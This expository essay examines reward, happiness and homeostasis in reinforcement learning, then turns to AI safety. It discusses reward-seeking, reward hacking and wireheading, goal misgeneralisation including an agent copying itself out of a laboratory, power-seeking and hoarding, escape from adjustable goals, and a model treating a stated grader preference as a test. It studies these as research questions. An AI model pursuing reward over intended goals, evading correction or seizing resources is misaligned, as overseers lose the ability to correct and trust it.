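| Gambles on £2 or nothing, and wins £2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1.15 |
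| Gambles on £2 or nothing, and gets nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.45 |
| Gambles on losing £2 or nothing, and loses nothing | 0 | −1 | +1 | +0.45 |

The last two gambles both end with £0, but one lowers happiness and the other raises it. Rutledge's team suggest that a one-hour flight delay could please the average passenger if the airline had first announced a 50% chance of a six-hour delay.

The researchers found the same pattern in two further laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people. Many of these people had also taken part in the first experiment, so the three samples contained only 37 different people. In one experiment, the screen always showed how much the participant had earned so far. In the other, it hid the outcomes of half the gambles. Choosing a good gamble raised happiness even when the participant never learned the result. A phone app then collected more than 200,000 ratings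 from 18,420 players. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group.

These results support a role for expectations, but they are weaker evidence that happiness is the temporal-difference error. Being offered a good gamble produces a positive error of about its expected value, EV, and the outcome then produces an error of R − EV, where R is the payout. If both errors had equal weight, EV would cancel out and only R would remain. With the fitted weights, the total is 0.35EV + 0.8(R − EV) = 0.8R − 0.45EV, so the expectation affects the total only because the second error has a larger weight than the first.

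Daswani and Leike ran into this problem when they tested their definition on the app data. Across 17,658 players, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for the equation from Rutledge's team and 0.59 for a running total of rewards that gave recent ones more weight. They call the result inconclusive because the average trial was worth close to nothing, which made happiness by their definition hard to distinguish from reward.

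### Later findings on mood

In 2021 Vanhasbroeck and colleagues published a preregistered replication of *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* that confirmed most of its results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* fitted the equation to four more datasets, adding a term for gradual drift in mood. The extended equation accounted for 64 to 69% of the variance in one laboratory sample and two online samples, and 47% in a clinical sample. Prediction errors again had a larger weight than expectations.

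Another experiment fits the definition less well. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people choose repeatedly between two cars with different chances of winning. The size of the prize varied independently of these chances, so it gave no information about which car was more likely to win. Participants' happiness depended on how surprising a win or loss was, but not on whether the prize was larger than expected. A temporal-difference error would reflect both. Happiness in this task seems to have depended on the part of the error that helped participants learn which car to choose, rather than on the full difference between actual and expected reward.

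Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016) found in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* that unequal outcomes lowered average happiness, whether the participant or their partner got more. An agent's prediction error could reflect this effect only if its reward depended on what others received.

Evidence that dopamine affects happiness is limited. According to slides from the Max Planck UCL Centre (2016), boosting dopamine made people happier after small rewards in an experiment with 30 participants. In the 2014 study, activity in the ventral striatum predicted later happiness ratings, but the researchers could not show that the rewards affected happiness through this activity.

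The equation also contains a constant, w₀, which *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* interprets as a person's baseline happiness. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that their definition does not explain why people have different baselines.

### Joy, distress, hope and fear

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) extends the idea to emotions in general. Joy is a positive temporal-difference error and distress a negative one. Hope and fear are errors that arise while an animal imagines a possible future, so they require a model of what its actions might lead to. For example, Broekens's six-year-old son climbed rocks without fear because he did not imagine falling. The boy's mother was afraid when he looked into a ravine, although she was holding on to him.

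Disappointment needs memory as well. Suppose a ticket pays 800 if three coin tosses all come up heads. It is worth 100 at the start, 200 after one head and 400 after two. The first two heads bring joy, with prediction errors of +100 and +200, and a tail on the third toss brings an error of −400. Any learner that computes these errors would register the loss, but Broekens reserves "disappointment" for animals that can also recognise that they had hoped for too much.

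On this theory, strong emotions become rarer as an animal learns, which Broekens offers as one reason adults are less emotional than children. Fear on a dangerous mountain path fades over the hours because the walker comes to think a slip is less likely. In simulations of a walk along a slippery cliff, agents showed more fear if they imagined more possible futures, and less if they assumed more control over their own steps. The simulations show that the theory's definition of fear roughly matches how people use the word, but they do not test whether human fear works this way, because the researchers calculated the agents' fear from that definition.

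Broekens classes pain and hunger among the rewards and punishments from which an animal calculates its prediction errors, not as emotions. He also says that a machine running these algorithms simulates emotions without having them, just as a weather simulation produces no rain.

The theory has trouble with harm that is certain. If a prisoner knows that guards will beat him every day at noon, and has fully learned what the beating is like, he has no prediction error when it happens or when he imagines it. Broekens accepts that agents do not fear what they know completely and are fully used to. On this account, the prisoner would still feel pain, but he would not feel distress or dread.

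### Is an expected pleasure still a pleasure?

The same problem applies to pleasure. Someone who has the same good coffee every morning may know exactly how it will taste and still enjoy it, but if happiness is prediction error, the coffee adds nothing to their happiness.

The consequences are more serious for an agent that suffers. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always receives −1 learns to estimate its discounted future reward at −10. Its happiness is then −1 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 0, the same as for a well-informed agent that always receives +1. If someone lowered the first agent's estimate to −20 and kept it there, its happiness would become −1 − 18 + 20 = +1, though its life would be no better. Daswani and Leike wanted a theory of happiness to help people treat algorithms well, but this measure would be a poor guide.

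They reply that reward corresponds to pleasure, which is different from happiness. The coffee drinker feels pleasure without becoming happier. Broekens similarly writes that a world full of rewards would feel very comfortable even after the joy had faded. This distinction makes the definition consistent, but how well an agent's life is going then depends on pleasure as well as happiness. The problem of the added constant also returns, because someone has to decide which level of reward counts as neutral.

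Another possible reply is that people rarely expect anything with complete certainty. As in the example of the light and the delay, the error moves to the first event that predicts the reward, so the coffee drinker might be pleased each morning on smelling the coffee. But a well-informed person's errors average zero, so negative errors at other times must balance these moments.

Prediction error is a better measure of good news than of enjoyment. The gambling experiments cannot settle whether it measures enjoyment, because the offers kept changing and nobody received a pleasure they had long expected. Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking counts against equating the two, since rats with almost no dopamine in the striatum still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. Prediction errors also cannot easily explain the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners. Rutledge's team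 suggest that life satisfaction may reflect momentary happiness added up over a long period, but if that happiness were only prediction error, the winners' advantage should have stopped growing once they were used to the money.

### Choosing goals by expected prediction error

An agent might still use prediction errors to decide what to attempt next. In *Subjective functions*, which appeared in December 2025, Gershman considers an agent that sets its own goals. Each goal is a state, and the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 otherwise. If it chose goals by their value, it would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman proposes that it should choose by *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the errors it can expect while pursuing the goal:

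U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Writing out the errors gives

[r₀ + γV̂(s₁) − V̂(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV̂(s₂) − V̂(s₁)] + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂(s₀)

The later estimates cancel, as in potential-based shaping. The expected value of the remaining rewards is the true value V, so

U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

The derivation assumes that the estimates stay fixed, or change only slowly, while the agent adds up the errors. V is the value of the policy the agent will actually follow, so it includes any improvement the agent makes while pursuing the goal. Subtracting V̂(s₀) matters when the agent chooses between goals, because each goal has its own estimate, but it does not affect the best way to reach a goal once the agent has chosen it.

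Suppose a household robot has a discount factor of 0.9, and each attempt ends when it reaches its goal. It can already reach its charger in two steps, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81. With practice it could open a drawer in five steps, which would be worth 0.59, but it currently estimates that value at 0.20. It can never touch the ceiling, but its initial estimate for that goal is 0.10. The last column shows a mixed score that Gershman also proposes, αV + (1 − α)U, with α = 0.2.

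| Goal | True value | Estimate | Expected prediction error | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger (mastered) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Open the drawer (learnable) | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Touch the ceiling (impossible) | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.08 |

The robot chooses the drawer. Once it has mastered the drawer and no longer expects any success with the ceiling, the expected prediction error is 0 for all three goals, so this measure alone does not distinguish a mastered goal from an impossible one. The mixed score does, because it is 0.16 for the charger, 0.12 for the drawer and 0 for the ceiling.

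Random outcomes do not trap such an agent the way a noisy television traps one rewarded for surprise. If its goal is for a coin to land heads, good and bad surprises cancel out on average once it has learned the odds.

Gershman cites several findings in support. Many people prefer wages that rise over time, even if the total is lower. In an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, children told to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it tended to choose one they had to jump for. This shows that children at play do not just minimise effort. It is less clear that they expected a positive prediction error, since four- and five-year-olds already know how to jump. The happiness ratings from the gambling game also do not show that people choose goals to get prediction errors.

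### Can the agent fool itself?

An agent that sets its own rewards could declare everything rewarding. Gershman argues that expected prediction error is hard to cheat this way, because the agent's estimates would rise to match the rewards and the error would fall to 0. This is right once the estimates have caught up, but the agent gains until then. If it could keep doubling its rewards, they could stay ahead of its estimates. Fixing the reward for reaching a goal at 1, as in Gershman's main example, prevents this.

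Low estimates are a more serious weakness, because U rises as V̂ falls. If the robot's estimate for the charger were stuck at 0.20, the charger's expected prediction error would be 0.81 − 0.20 = 0.61. That exceeds the drawer's 0.39, so the robot would keep returning to its charger and find it better than expected every time. Daswani and Leike pointed out in 2015 that an agent could make itself happy at every step by keeping its estimates low enough, but it would then not act sensibly.

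The measure itself does not prevent deliberate cheating, but the design of the whole agent can, if it keeps the learning rule out of the agent's control. The part that chooses goals must not be able to slow learning, erase memories or select which experiences the agent learns from.

An estimate can also stay low without cheating. Gershman discusses a 1974 experiment in which pigeons could choose an option that always gave food or one that gave it half the time. They preferred the second when a coloured light signalled whether food was coming. He suggests that the delay between light and food made the pigeons underestimate the food's value. If so, they kept choosing an option that pleasantly surprised them, even though it gave them half as much food.

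### An unknown true value

The formula also requires a number the agent does not have. If the robot knew the drawer was worth 0.59, it could correct its estimate, and the expected error would disappear. It needs a separate reason to think its estimate is too low.

For a goal it has already tried, the robot can subtract the reward it expected from the reward it obtained. The difference is noisy for a single attempt, but a record of many attempts comes close to measuring learning progress. To estimate the difference for an untried goal, the robot would have to generalise from similar goals, and it might mistake an impossible goal for a difficult one.

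The proposal did not include a working algorithm, and Gershman says it is not fully worked out as a practical method. A revised version still leaves future experiments to determine which settings work, whether the method can handle very large numbers of goals, and whether it predicts the goals people choose. Such experiments should include an easy goal that the agent persistently underestimates. An agent guided by learning progress would stop choosing that goal because its predictions were not improving, whereas one guided by expected prediction error would keep choosing it.

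## Rewards tied to bodily needs that can be satisfied

An agent that chooses goals by expected prediction error stops choosing a goal once its predictions are accurate. An animal, by contrast, stops eating because it is sated. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn whatever reduces their drives, such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into a reward function. This function also partly explains why juice is rewarding at all.

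### Set point, drive and reward

In this theory, every quantity the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a current level h and a set point h*. The drive is the distance between the two, combined over all quantities:

D(H) = (Σ|h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the levels together, and the constants n and m determine the shape of the function. If a meal changes the levels by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

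r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If there is only one need, and n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 10.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The same meal can be a large reward or a punishment, whether or not the agent expected it. Larger meals also give less reward per unit. At level 60, one portion earns 700 and a double portion earns 1,200. The agent therefore prefers one certain portion to a coin toss between two portions and none, which earns 600 on average. Keramati and Gutkin count this risk aversion in the theory's favour, since animals often show it.

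Needs can also interfere with each other. With n = 4 and m = 2, the values in the table stay the same for a single need. But if the agent is also 40 units short of water, the meal at level 60 earns a reward of 427 instead of 700. Similarly, hunger in animals suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces their appetite for phosphorus.

If the agent lost no reward when its need grew, it could keep earning 700 forever by vomiting and eating again, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist rode in circles. The formula prevents this because the agent loses exactly the 700 it earned from the meal when it falls back from 70 to 60.

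### Maximising reward by staying near the set point

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward also keeps its body as stable as it can. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and one step later as a gain multiplied by an extra factor of γ. The agent cannot change D₀, so if γ is below 1, the policy with the highest discounted reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the equation also holds for endless paths if the drive stays bounded.

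Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last drives, because the drives in between cancel. Suppose one agent starts with a drive of 100 and immediately eats until its drive is zero, earning 100. Another starts at the same level but lets its drive grow to 400 before eating, earning −300 and then +400. Both agents earn 100 in total. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second agent earns −300 + 360 = 60, while the first still earns 100.

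Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offer this as a reason why animals discount. But the argument depends on defining reward as a *reduction* in drive. If each agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step, the second agent would lose 400 and the first nothing, even without discounting.

The two definitions are closely related. The reward for one step can be written as

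D₀ − D₁ = [D₀ − γD₁] − (1 − γ)D₁

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, with the negative of the drive as the potential, so it does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty proportional to the drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) also mentions the connection with shaping. Shaping is useful in practice because a meal earns one large reward immediately, rather than slightly smaller penalties from then on.

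Because the sum includes future drives, the agent may accept a deviation now to prevent a bigger one later. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, which Hull's original theory could not explain. Fever may be another example, in which the body tolerates a high temperature because it helps clear an infection.

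An agent that learns by trial and error might kill itself while finding out which levels are dangerous. In simulations, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 trials. But each action moved an agent by only one unit, and the agent could always step back, so the result doesn't show that trial and error is safe when a single mistake can be fatal, as it is for an animal at the edge of a cliff.

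### Hitting a target instead of collecting as much as possible

Homeostasis belongs to a larger group of tasks in which more is not always better. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) presents a single method for many of these tasks. The method adds a running account of past rewards, called the *stock*, to the agent's state. An agent that should collect exactly three apples starts with a stock of −3, gains 1 per apple, and tries to finish as close to 0 as possible. The same trained agent will collect two apples if it starts at −2. In the video game Pong, a single agent learned to reach various scores on request. The method also covers tasks with constraints and tasks in which the worst outcomes matter most.

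With discounting, a stock c becomes c′ = (c + r)/γ after a reward r, so a shortage grows if the agent ignores it. Ávila Pires and colleagues worked out when such a goal is equivalent to maximising an ordinary reward, and what that reward must be. If the goal is to bring the stock's distance from zero, d(c), as low as possible, the reward is

d(c) − γd(c′) = d(c) − d(c + r)

The right-hand side is Keramati and Gutkin's reduction in drive. The γ on the left cancels the growth of the shortage between steps.

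The two objectives still differ in a way the article does not discuss. In the newer formulation, only the discounted total of what the agent takes in has to match the target, so the agent loses no reward just for being hungry. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is 36 units short. It can take in 36 units now, or wait a step until the shortage has grown to 40 and take in 40 units. Both choices earn a discounted reward of 36, since 0.9 × 40 = 36. An agent that also loses reward as its shortage grows would earn only −4 + 36 = 32 by waiting, so it would eat now.

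The method's guarantees cover plain distance in endless discounted tasks, but squared distance only in tasks of limited length. Ávila Pires and colleagues also describe a version that penalises only shortages. This seems a better model of hunger, since an animal that has overeaten does not usually work to become hungry again.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

None of this explains how behaviour can change as soon as a need appears. The hardest case to explain is the experiment in which salt-deprived rats approached a lever they had learned to avoid, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. In Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, the 12 rats first learned that one lever predicted salt, another predicted sugar water and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away from the salt lever,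 and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The drugs took effect overnight, and the next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever within seconds of its first appearance that day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so they were not simply more excitable. Over 80% of the rats also made the facial movements that Berridge uses as a sign of liking.

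Later that day the rats tasted the salt water and seemed to enjoy it. Five days afterwards, when their sodium levels were back to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever. Their most recent experience of the salt had been good, so a value updated by experience should have stayed higher.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes salt-deprived rats that sought out bitter or sour drinks which experimenters had once mixed with salt. But in some earlier studies, rats did not repeat actions that had once earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived of it. Instant revaluation may therefore be easier for cues than for actions.

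Dopamine responses to the taste of salt also depend on need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the activity of rats' dopamine neurons fell below normal when the animals tasted salt, but after sodium depletion the neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar. A drive-reduction reward can account for this, because the rat needs the salt when it tastes it. The rats' response to the lever is harder to explain because it came before they tasted anything.

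### How a cue could change its value

One option is to make the bodily state an input to the policy. Singh and colleagues' agents, for example, could tell whether they were hungry or thirsty. A reader's comment on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by Beren Millidge, compares this to playing slot machines whose odds change from time to time, with a coloured light that shows the current odds. The player can learn which machine to use for each colour. This works for hunger, which an animal experiences daily. But the salt-deprived rats had never been short of salt before, so nothing in their training would have taught them to go to the salt lever in that state.

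Planning with a model of the world does better because the rat can recalculate what salt is worth now. Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives this value if the agent has learned to predict K, the outcome's effect. If the table above described salt instead of energy, a dose would be worth −100 to a rat at its set point and 700 to one at level 60.

There is independent evidence that animals calculate reward from a predicted effect on their bodily needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for water delivered straight into the stomach, although both quenched their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the taste of water to estimate how much thirst the water will relieve.

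Robinson and Berridge agree that the rats must have remembered the taste. They stress that this differs from remembering how *good* the taste was, since a planner that relied on its past enjoyment of salt would have stayed away. Their formula adds log κ to the learned reward, where κ depends on the bodily state. If the learned reward is −1, it stays at −1 when κ = 1 and becomes about +1.3 when κ = 10. This describes the reversal, but κ has to rise for the salt lever and not for the others, so the formula assumes the link between lever and need that it should explain.

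Millidge doubts that planning is the answer. Hunger comes and goes all day, and if every change made an animal's learned values obsolete, they would do more harm than good. Insects also adjust their behaviour to their needs, without a cortex to plan with. Millidge therefore proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and combines them according to current need. If the total reward is

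r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

then, for a fixed policy π,

V^π = w₁V₁^π + w₂V₂^π + …

This holds because the weights do not affect where a fixed policy takes the agent, so the expected sum of the combined rewards is the weighted sum of the expected sums of the separate rewards. Suppose a rat has learned that a lever predicts 0.9 units of saltiness. With a weight of −1, the lever is worth −0.9. If a lack of sodium changes the weight to +2, the lever's value becomes +1.8 without any relearning. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes how the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, might adjust learned values to bodily needs.

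The equation is limited because it assumes a fixed policy. Suppose an agent can go to a kitchen or a stream. The stream provides 2 units of water. The kitchen has a cupboard with food and a tap that provides 10 units of water, but the agent has always been hungry there and has always chosen the cupboard, so its learned water value for the kitchen is 0. When it gets thirsty, it compares 0 with 2 and walks to the stream. A planner that knew about the tap would have gone to the kitchen. Millidge writes that choosing the action with the highest combined value gives an optimal policy, but in general this choice only improves on the old policy.

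Reweighting also assumes that present needs will last. The rats that warmed up before their alcohol arrived were not yet cold, so a weight based on their current temperature would not have motivated them to act. Keramati and Gutkin make this objection to Berridge's theory, and it applies equally to Millidge's.

Combining whole policies is even riskier than combining values. Millidge points to *linear reinforcement learning*, where policies learned for separate rewards can be blended mathematically, and to signs that this works approximately in neural networks. A reader objected that a driver at a junction may have good reasons to turn left and others to turn right, but should not steer halfway between the two. The brain would need a way to choose one plan and suppress the other, and another reader thought the basal ganglia provide it.

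The salt experiment makes it unlikely that bodily state is merely an input to a learned policy, but it does not distinguish planning from reweighting, because both require the rat to store the link between lever and salt separately from how much it wants salt, and both predict that it will approach the lever. An experiment modelled on the kitchen could do so by testing whether a newly salt-deprived rat takes a path to salt that it knows about but has never chosen.

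### Would goals that can be satisfied make AI safer?

Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that maximise something without limit, since more money, computing power or influence would nearly always help them get more of it. Millidge argues that a goal with a set point is safer. A person, for example, wants enough food to get on with other things, not as much food as possible. An AI has much less reason to gather power if its target is easy to reach, especially if a broad range of outcomes is good enough.

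Millidge also argues that a simple outside system can redirect a complicated learner without retraining it. The hypothalamus, a small and ancient part of the brain, adjusts what the far larger cortex pursues, and people rarely resist it. Millidge calls these mechanisms *hedonic loops* and sees them as proof of the claim. Engineers might use a similar system to change an AI's goals while it runs, or to limit how hard the AI pursues them.

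Such a loop need not store a set point. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and when there is little fat, the low leptin level makes certain neurons more active, which makes the animal hungry. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that nothing in this circuit seems to compare a measurement with a target. Keramati and Gutkin answer a similar objection by saying that any system of this kind settles at some level, and that one can write down a drive function with its minimum at that level.

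The argument from bounded goals is weakened because an agent that has reached a set point may still be unsure of staying there. Suppose an agent would have a drive of 1,600 if all its food supplies failed, and each supply has an independent 10% chance of failing. The next table shows how much another supply is worth to the agent.

| Number of supplies | Expected drive from failure | Gain from the latest supply |
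|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | – |
| 1 | 160 | 1,440 |
| 2 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.144 |

The gain from each additional supply shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so an agent that faces no penalty for collecting supplies will keep doing so even when full. If it loses 1 unit of reward for each supply, it stops at four. An agent that earned a fixed reward of 2 per supply would never stop under the same penalty. Bounded goals therefore make it easier to discourage hoarding, provided the designer sets a penalty that reflects the harm to others. Using squared distance partly offsets this advantage, because doubling a possible shortage makes protection against it four times as valuable.

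Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued formally that agents which accept any good-enough outcome also tend to seek power. Turner said in a reply to Millidge that these particular arguments probably don't apply to the real-world behaviour people call satisficing.

The effect of an error in the reward depends on where the error occurs. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for tasty food, whether or not the agent is hungry. With squared distance, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. For meals of 10 units, a bonus of 200 raises it from 100 to 110. The agent eats too much but still stops, because the penalty for overshooting grows until it outweighs any fixed bonus. A faulty energy gauge would have a worse effect. If the reading were stuck at 60 and the agent calculated rewards from the predicted effect of each meal,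 it would assign every meal a reward of 700 and never stop eating.

The argument about control also has exceptions among humans, the species that inspired it. Millidge mentions people with bulimia, who interfere with the loop by vomiting, and suspects that many people would remove their own loops if they could feel pleasure without building up a tolerance. One reader objected more generally that adjustable goals help only while somebody can adjust them. An AI that had gained independence would pursue whatever goals it had at the time.

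### Several needs at once

Roland Pihlakas has argued since 2017 that an AI should have several goals with set points, and *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* restates the argument. The mathematics gives some support. Suppose an agent is at level 60 for both food and water, each with a set point of 100, and its reward is the reduction in the sum of the squared distances from those set points. Twenty units of food would earn 1,200, while ten units each of food and water would earn 1,400, so the agent does better by attending to both needs. If every unit of food instead earned a fixed reward slightly above that of water, the agent would take only food.

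People seem to strike a similar balance. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, cite an experiment in which participants had to keep two assets balanced. Their choices depended on both what was on offer and which asset they lacked. The paper suggests that people also form set points for things like financial security and moral worth. This would extend the theory to goals with no physiological basis, though a set point for moral worth is much harder to measure than one for blood sugar.

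An agent may be unable to reach all its set points at once. A system that must keep a building at 21 degrees and its electricity use below a limit may manage both in spring but fail in a heatwave. As long as it cannot meet both, it has some drive left and so a continuing reason to look for more resources. The argument that a satisfied agent has little use for power does not apply during that time.

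*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can handle such goals over many steps. The models had to manage a renewable resource, keep one quantity near a target, keep several near their targets, or balance several goals that had no upper limit but brought diminishing returns. In early runs, the two models tested largely succeeded with a single target. With several goals, models often behaved sensibly at first and then began to maximise one goal at the expense of the others, as if it had no target.

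On the resource task, the two models failed in opposite ways. One let the resource build up to its maximum and then consumed too little, often repeating its earlier actions in a loop. The other consumed so much that the resource grew back more slowly, though it never ran out. Both failures began when the models' context windows were still far from full, so running out of context does not explain them.

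These models received their goals as instructions and were not trained on a drive-reduction reward, so the results do not show how an agent trained on such a reward would behave. Newer models may also do better. Still, the results show that telling a model when to stop is not enough to make it stop. The failures came after a period of good behaviour, so a short test would have missed them.

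## Whether reward training makes a model seek reward

A reward function determines which behavior training reinforces, but researchers disagree about what the trained model then pursues. Some think reward only shapes the model, which may end up with quite different goals. Others think a capable model that understands its own training will come to pursue reward itself, because doing so works in every environment.

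Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defends the first view. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person would qualify by choosing the brain's reward signal alone over pizza that produced no signal. An agent that just likes pizza will also collect a lot of reward, so collecting it is not enough to qualify.

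### Turner's argument

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE use the reward only to update the policy. The policy need not receive the reward as an input, and a developer can run the trained network without a reward function.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens computations like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". Nothing in the network concerns the button yet, so the update can't strengthen a desire for it.

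Later the robot becomes clever enough to learn what the button does, and it could plan to press the button itself. But it judges this plan by the goals it already has. Pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and the rubbish would stay on the floor, so a robot that wants a clean room has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks this is also why people rarely *wirehead*, or take direct control of their own reward signal.

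Turner has narrowed the argument twice. In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. This is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, so in November 2022 Turner changed the claim to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with a learned model of the world.

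One objection is that some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. An algorithm that worked out the value of every situation would assign a high value to cocaine on the other side of the world, and the agent would go and get it. But a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself, so it could never gather the experience the proofs require.

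### Running past the coin

The robot learned to head north-east because every maze in training had its exit there. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that coincided with the rewarded one only during training. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced another example by training an agent on a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

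Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking, in which the reward function itself rewards the wrong behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward function may be good, but the agent's learned values depart from it in unfamiliar situations. An agent that plans ahead consults its learned values before it acts and receives the reward only afterwards, so a correction would come too late if its plan were to copy itself out of the laboratory.

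The coin game supports part of Turner's case, because an agent trained on a reward for coins did not even learn to want coins. Turner argues more generally that if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, but few people aim for it.

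This reasoning leaves reward-seeking as one possible outcome. The goals "go right", "get the coin" and "do whatever earns reward" all produce the same behaviour in training, so something other than that behaviour must determine which one the model learns.

### The case for reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set out reasons to expect the third. With the steps spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

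1. Training makes a way of thinking more common if it leads to more reward.
2. Graders make mistakes, so a model that does what its developers intended sometimes loses reward.
3. A model that works out what the grader rewards, and does that, avoids these losses in every environment.
4. Language models have read about graders and reinforcement learning before their reward training starts, so they can have such thoughts from the outset.
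5. Long training in many environments therefore makes these thoughts more common.

A designer can fix the coin-game agent by moving the coin around during training. This does not work on a reward-seeker, which follows the reward wherever the designer moves it. If the grader never errs, a well-intentioned model and a reward-seeker receive the same reward, so training favours neither, but if the grader does err, training favours the reward-seeker.

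The fourth step is a reply to Turner's claim that early in training a model has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not analysed agents that start out as language models, and has since accepted that these models already know what reward is. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

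### Rats at a lever and people who avoid drugs

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for brain stimulation. Some of the rats spent so much of the hour pressing the stimulation lever that they starved.

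Once an animal can reach its own reward signal, ordinary learning can draw it away from what the signal was for. But the experimenters gave these rats the lever, and the rats learned to press it much as they would have learned to press it for food, without planning to take over their reward system. Turner allows for such cases, and recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can predict how pressing the button would affect it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

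People can predict that a highly addictive drug would make them addicted, and many avoid it for that reason. Byrnes describes this as a conflict in which the brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but the person acts on learned values that rate it as bad. Some people also change their reward function to match their values. For example, an alcoholic may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

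Byrnes offers this as an example of goal misgeneralisation. It looks like good sense to the person, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent overruling that function and then editing it.

The drug example is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it looks. Addiction brings misery later, so a far-sighted person who cared only about reward might also refuse the drug. A drug with no later harm would be a better test. Turner concedes that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. Humans probably care about reward to some extent, but Turner claims that reward is seldom their main motive.

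### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a language model seeks reward, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, since the model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't work well either. In one transcript, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took such a statement for a test and chose the style that users were said to prefer.

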